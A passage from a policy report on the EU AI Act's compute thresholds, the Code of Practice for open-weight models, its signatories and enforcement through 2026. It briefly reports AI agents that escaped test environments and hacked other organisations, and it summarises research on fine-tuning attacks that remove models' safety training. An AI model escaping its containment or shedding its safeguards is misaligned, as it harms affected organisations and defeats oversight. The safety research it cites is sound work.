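The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas benchmark results come only afterwards. Outsiders cannot check the number so easily. They can count an open model's parameters, but they usually have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups and their supporters ask the EU, among other things, to build the capacity to verify providers' compute claims.

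The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticised the thresholds for measuring only one dimension and saw them as departing from the technological neutrality of the Act's original design. The practical complaint is that compute misclassifies models in both directions. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, acknowledged both problems in early 2025, telling Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He thought the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks.

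Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France asked for an update before the rules took effect (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July 2025 Germany had joined France, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Researchers concerned about AI risks also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice. The chairs said that they had drafted the Code for 5 to 15 providers and feared that the threshold would capture too many.

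It is reasonable to worry that risk assessment designed for a handful of the largest laboratories may be out of proportion for the thirtieth company to pass 10^25 FLOP. But raising the threshold would solve only that problem. At 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk, but DeepSeek-V3 would still be below the threshold, along with more of the capable models released since. Lowering the threshold enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would bring in many weaker models as well. A higher threshold makes sense only if the Commission is also willing to designate capable models that fall below it. Designation has a further drawback for open models, because it removes their exemption.

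The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it must do so when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 FLOP in late 2026.

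There is also no official sign that the Commission has designated an open model. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, one of the AI Office's first important decisions on the Act was likely to be whether the systemic-risk rules apply to R1. The Office has not announced a decision. The Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though the Commission may protect trade secrets. Companies that build on an open model could use a complete list to check whether its provider still has the exemption.

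## The Code of Practice, open-weight releases and who signed

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out ways to meet the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk. It does not cover the training summary. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary.

### What signing does

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory can follow the Code instead of devising and defending its own method, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission also said in its July 2025 guidelines that it may count commitments in a signatory's favour when setting a fine. However, under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive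 evidence of compliance.

The measures in the Code's Transparency chapter do not apply to open-source models that meet the Act's conditions for exemption, unless they have systemic risk, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the text by one of the vice-chairs. The Copyright chapter applies to every signatory, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

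The provider of an open-weight model with a disqualifying licence is not exempt from the Transparency chapter. It must document the model, keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, and normally respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model.

Under the Copyright chapter, signatories that crawl the web must obey machine-readable rights reservations such as robots.txt, respect paywalls and avoid known piracy sites. They must also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works. Providers of closed models must ban infringing uses in their terms, but developers of open-source models need only warn against such uses in the documentation, so they don't have to add a licence restriction that might disqualify them from the exemption.

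### From the first draft to the final text

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The first draft listed what a provider's acceptable-use policy should contain, including how the provider monitors use and when it suspends users. These terms suit an online service with user accounts, but a developer cannot suspend someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. On the final documentation form, the provider only has to link to the policy or state that there is none.

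By the third draft, the Commission was pointing out the transparency exemption for certain open-source models. That draft had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk. The final text has 12, ten of them in the Safety and Security chapter. The cuts helped companies that publish very large models but did little for small exempt developers, which had never been subject to the systemic-risk commitments.

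Civil-society groups fought mainly over which risks providers must assess. Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because the third draft did not require providers to address threats to reliable information. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, such as non-consensual sexual images and threats to democratic processes, but they decide whether these count as systemic for their model. This gives them considerable discretion over image abuse, which is hard to police once people can run a model privately.

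### Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk

The Code's Safety and Security chapter allows a signatory to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk, but only after a full risk assessment and only if the signatory judges the risks acceptable. The signatory must leave a safety margin in case users improve the model or get round its safeguards. The safeguards must also be robust enough for the planned method of distribution, and the chapter mentions fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its restraints. This test is much harder to meet for downloadable weights than for a hosted model, where the developer can control who fine-tunes it and how.

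By the time the model reaches the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision, but it does not need the Office's approval. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. If the full report revealed a serious problem, the Office could still have a hosted service restricted, but thousands of people might already have copies of an open-weight model.

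Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised release by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty ends once the weights are publicly available for download. Until then, a developer planning an open release needs the same protection as any other signatory, since a thief could otherwise release the model before the developer had finished assessing it.

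Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. A thief gains little from stealing something weaker than what is already free. But a strong open release by one company can therefore lower the security required of all its competitors. The commitment includes no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. A cautious signatory would keep protecting any model that leads in a dangerous field. Article 55 of the Act has no such explicit exception, so a company outside the Code would have to argue that light protection was "adequate" for its model.

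The table shows what a developer can still do once the weights are public. The chapter gives most of the safeguards and monitoring methods as examples, so a developer that cannot use one may choose others.

| Measure in the chapter | After publication |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Still has an effect, though others can train the model on such material later |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Anyone with the weights can undo it |
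| Filtering or logging inputs and outputs | Possible only on services the developer runs |
| Giving access in stages | No longer possible for the published version |
| Offering safety tools to other companies | Possible, but users can ignore them |
| Watching code repositories, forums and known malware for misuse | Possible |
| Collecting user feedback and paying for reports of flaws | Possible |
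| Giving outside evaluators access | Possible, and publication itself provides some of it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Possible, but the developer depends on others to hear of them |
| Withdrawing or recalling the model | The developer can stop distributing it but cannot delete other people's copies |

Signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one way to do this, but a developer that publishes only a safety-trained version must still give evaluators the less restricted one, if it exists. The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections matter less for open weights, because a researcher can download the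 model without the developer's permission.

Incident reporting works less well for open models. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. The operator of a hosted model may find evidence in its own logs, but the developer of an open model has to rely on police reports, the press and users, so it may learn of an incident months later or not at all.

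### How much weight to put on assessment before release

Some researchers conclude that developers must rely mainly on assessing a model before release, since they can correct little afterwards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Their result undermines any assessment that measures only how a model behaves as released. Developers should instead assess what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it.

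OpenAI tried this before releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance the frontier. The method measures only what one team achieved with the techniques of the time, and outsiders can keep improving the model for years.

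Better safeguards could make the assessment easier to pass. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is promising for biology but harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge.

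Defenders of open releases object that regulators often compare an open model with a world in which the dangerous information does not exist. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to that from existing tools such as search engines and closed models. They found that earlier studies had not shown any added risk for several kinds of misuse. Bommasani later became a vice-chair for the Code's Transparency chapter.

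The Code only partly deserves the related complaint that regulators write rules for hosted models and then penalise open developers who cannot follow them. Its list of monitoring methods includes several that work for downloaded models, and it does not require a developer to log other people's use. The burden on open developers comes from the requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning. If a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon and its only safeguard was training to refuse such requests, a signatory could hardly justify publishing the weights. This restricts openness because of the risk, not because the Code was carelessly drafted.

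The Code also accepts part of the marginal-risk argument. A signatory can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different risks and has no known feature that makes it more dangerous. The signatory then doesn't have to give evaluators access for monitoring after release or publish summaries of its reports. The reference model can be another company's, but only if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, which weights alone rarely provide.

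Marginal risk is useful evidence in a risk assessment but should not replace it. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open release, each increase in risk may look small while the total grows a great deal. Commitment 6 has the same flaw, because each strong open model reduces the protection that weaker models need. A regulator should therefore also set an absolute limit on risk. The Code mostly leaves this to the signatories, which define their own levels of acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office.

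### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of them publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, weeks after announcing that it would sign, so its commitment to sign did not prevent an open release.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He warned that it would hold back advanced AI in Europe and the companies that build on it. Kaplan did not specify which measures he meant, and he made no argument about open weights. His statement is therefore weak evidence that the Code is unworkable for open models, although Meta was then the best-known Western company publishing very large ones. Meta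 had released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 under the licence that excludes Europeans.

Mistral signed the Code despite having wanted a delay. On 3 July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in an open letter asking for a two-year pause, covering the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused the next day, and Mistral announced within a week that it would sign. Signing was compatible with wanting a delay, since the Code was the easiest way to comply if the rules took effect on schedule.

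In December 2025 Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a licence that meets the Commission's conditions. The model has 41 billion active parameters, so by the Commission's formula its training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP only if Mistral had trained it on more than about 41 trillion tokens. If Mistral used fewer, it would not have to follow the Transparency chapter for this model, even though it signed that chapter.

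xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The company said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

No Chinese developer of leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, is on the list. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), these companies also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta and Mistral signed. The article says that signing might prompt Beijing to restrict exports of Chinese companies' most advanced weights, while staying out makes compliance in Europe more expensive for them. It also wrongly treats every leading Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters as having systemic risk; the Act has no such threshold. Their absence matters to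 European businesses because many now use Chinese models. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software.

Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission expects those that do not sign to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A small developer of an exempt model has little to explain beyond its copyright policy, so it loses less by not signing than Meta does.

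### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its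 informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta and Mistral were among five companies that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request. Whether any request concerned an open model is therefore unknown. The copyright requests are the most likely to have concerned one, because even exempt developers must publish a training summary. Questions about theft make little sense once a model's weights are public, though a developer could still receive them about an unreleased model.

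An exempt developer has reason to take such a request seriously, because the Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier reminded companies that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. For an open-weight model, such an order would stop the provider's distribution and might persuade large platforms to remove their copies, but it could not remove copies on private computers.

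The best-known cases so far concern closed models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. It was preparing formal investigations that could open as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

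These cases matter to open-weight developers because the incidents happened during testing. The Act generally exempts research before a model reaches the market, and legal experts doubt that the Commission can treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If it cannot, it will have less power to intervene before a developer releases an open model, while the developer can still decide against release. The Commission would also need enough staff to use that power. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.
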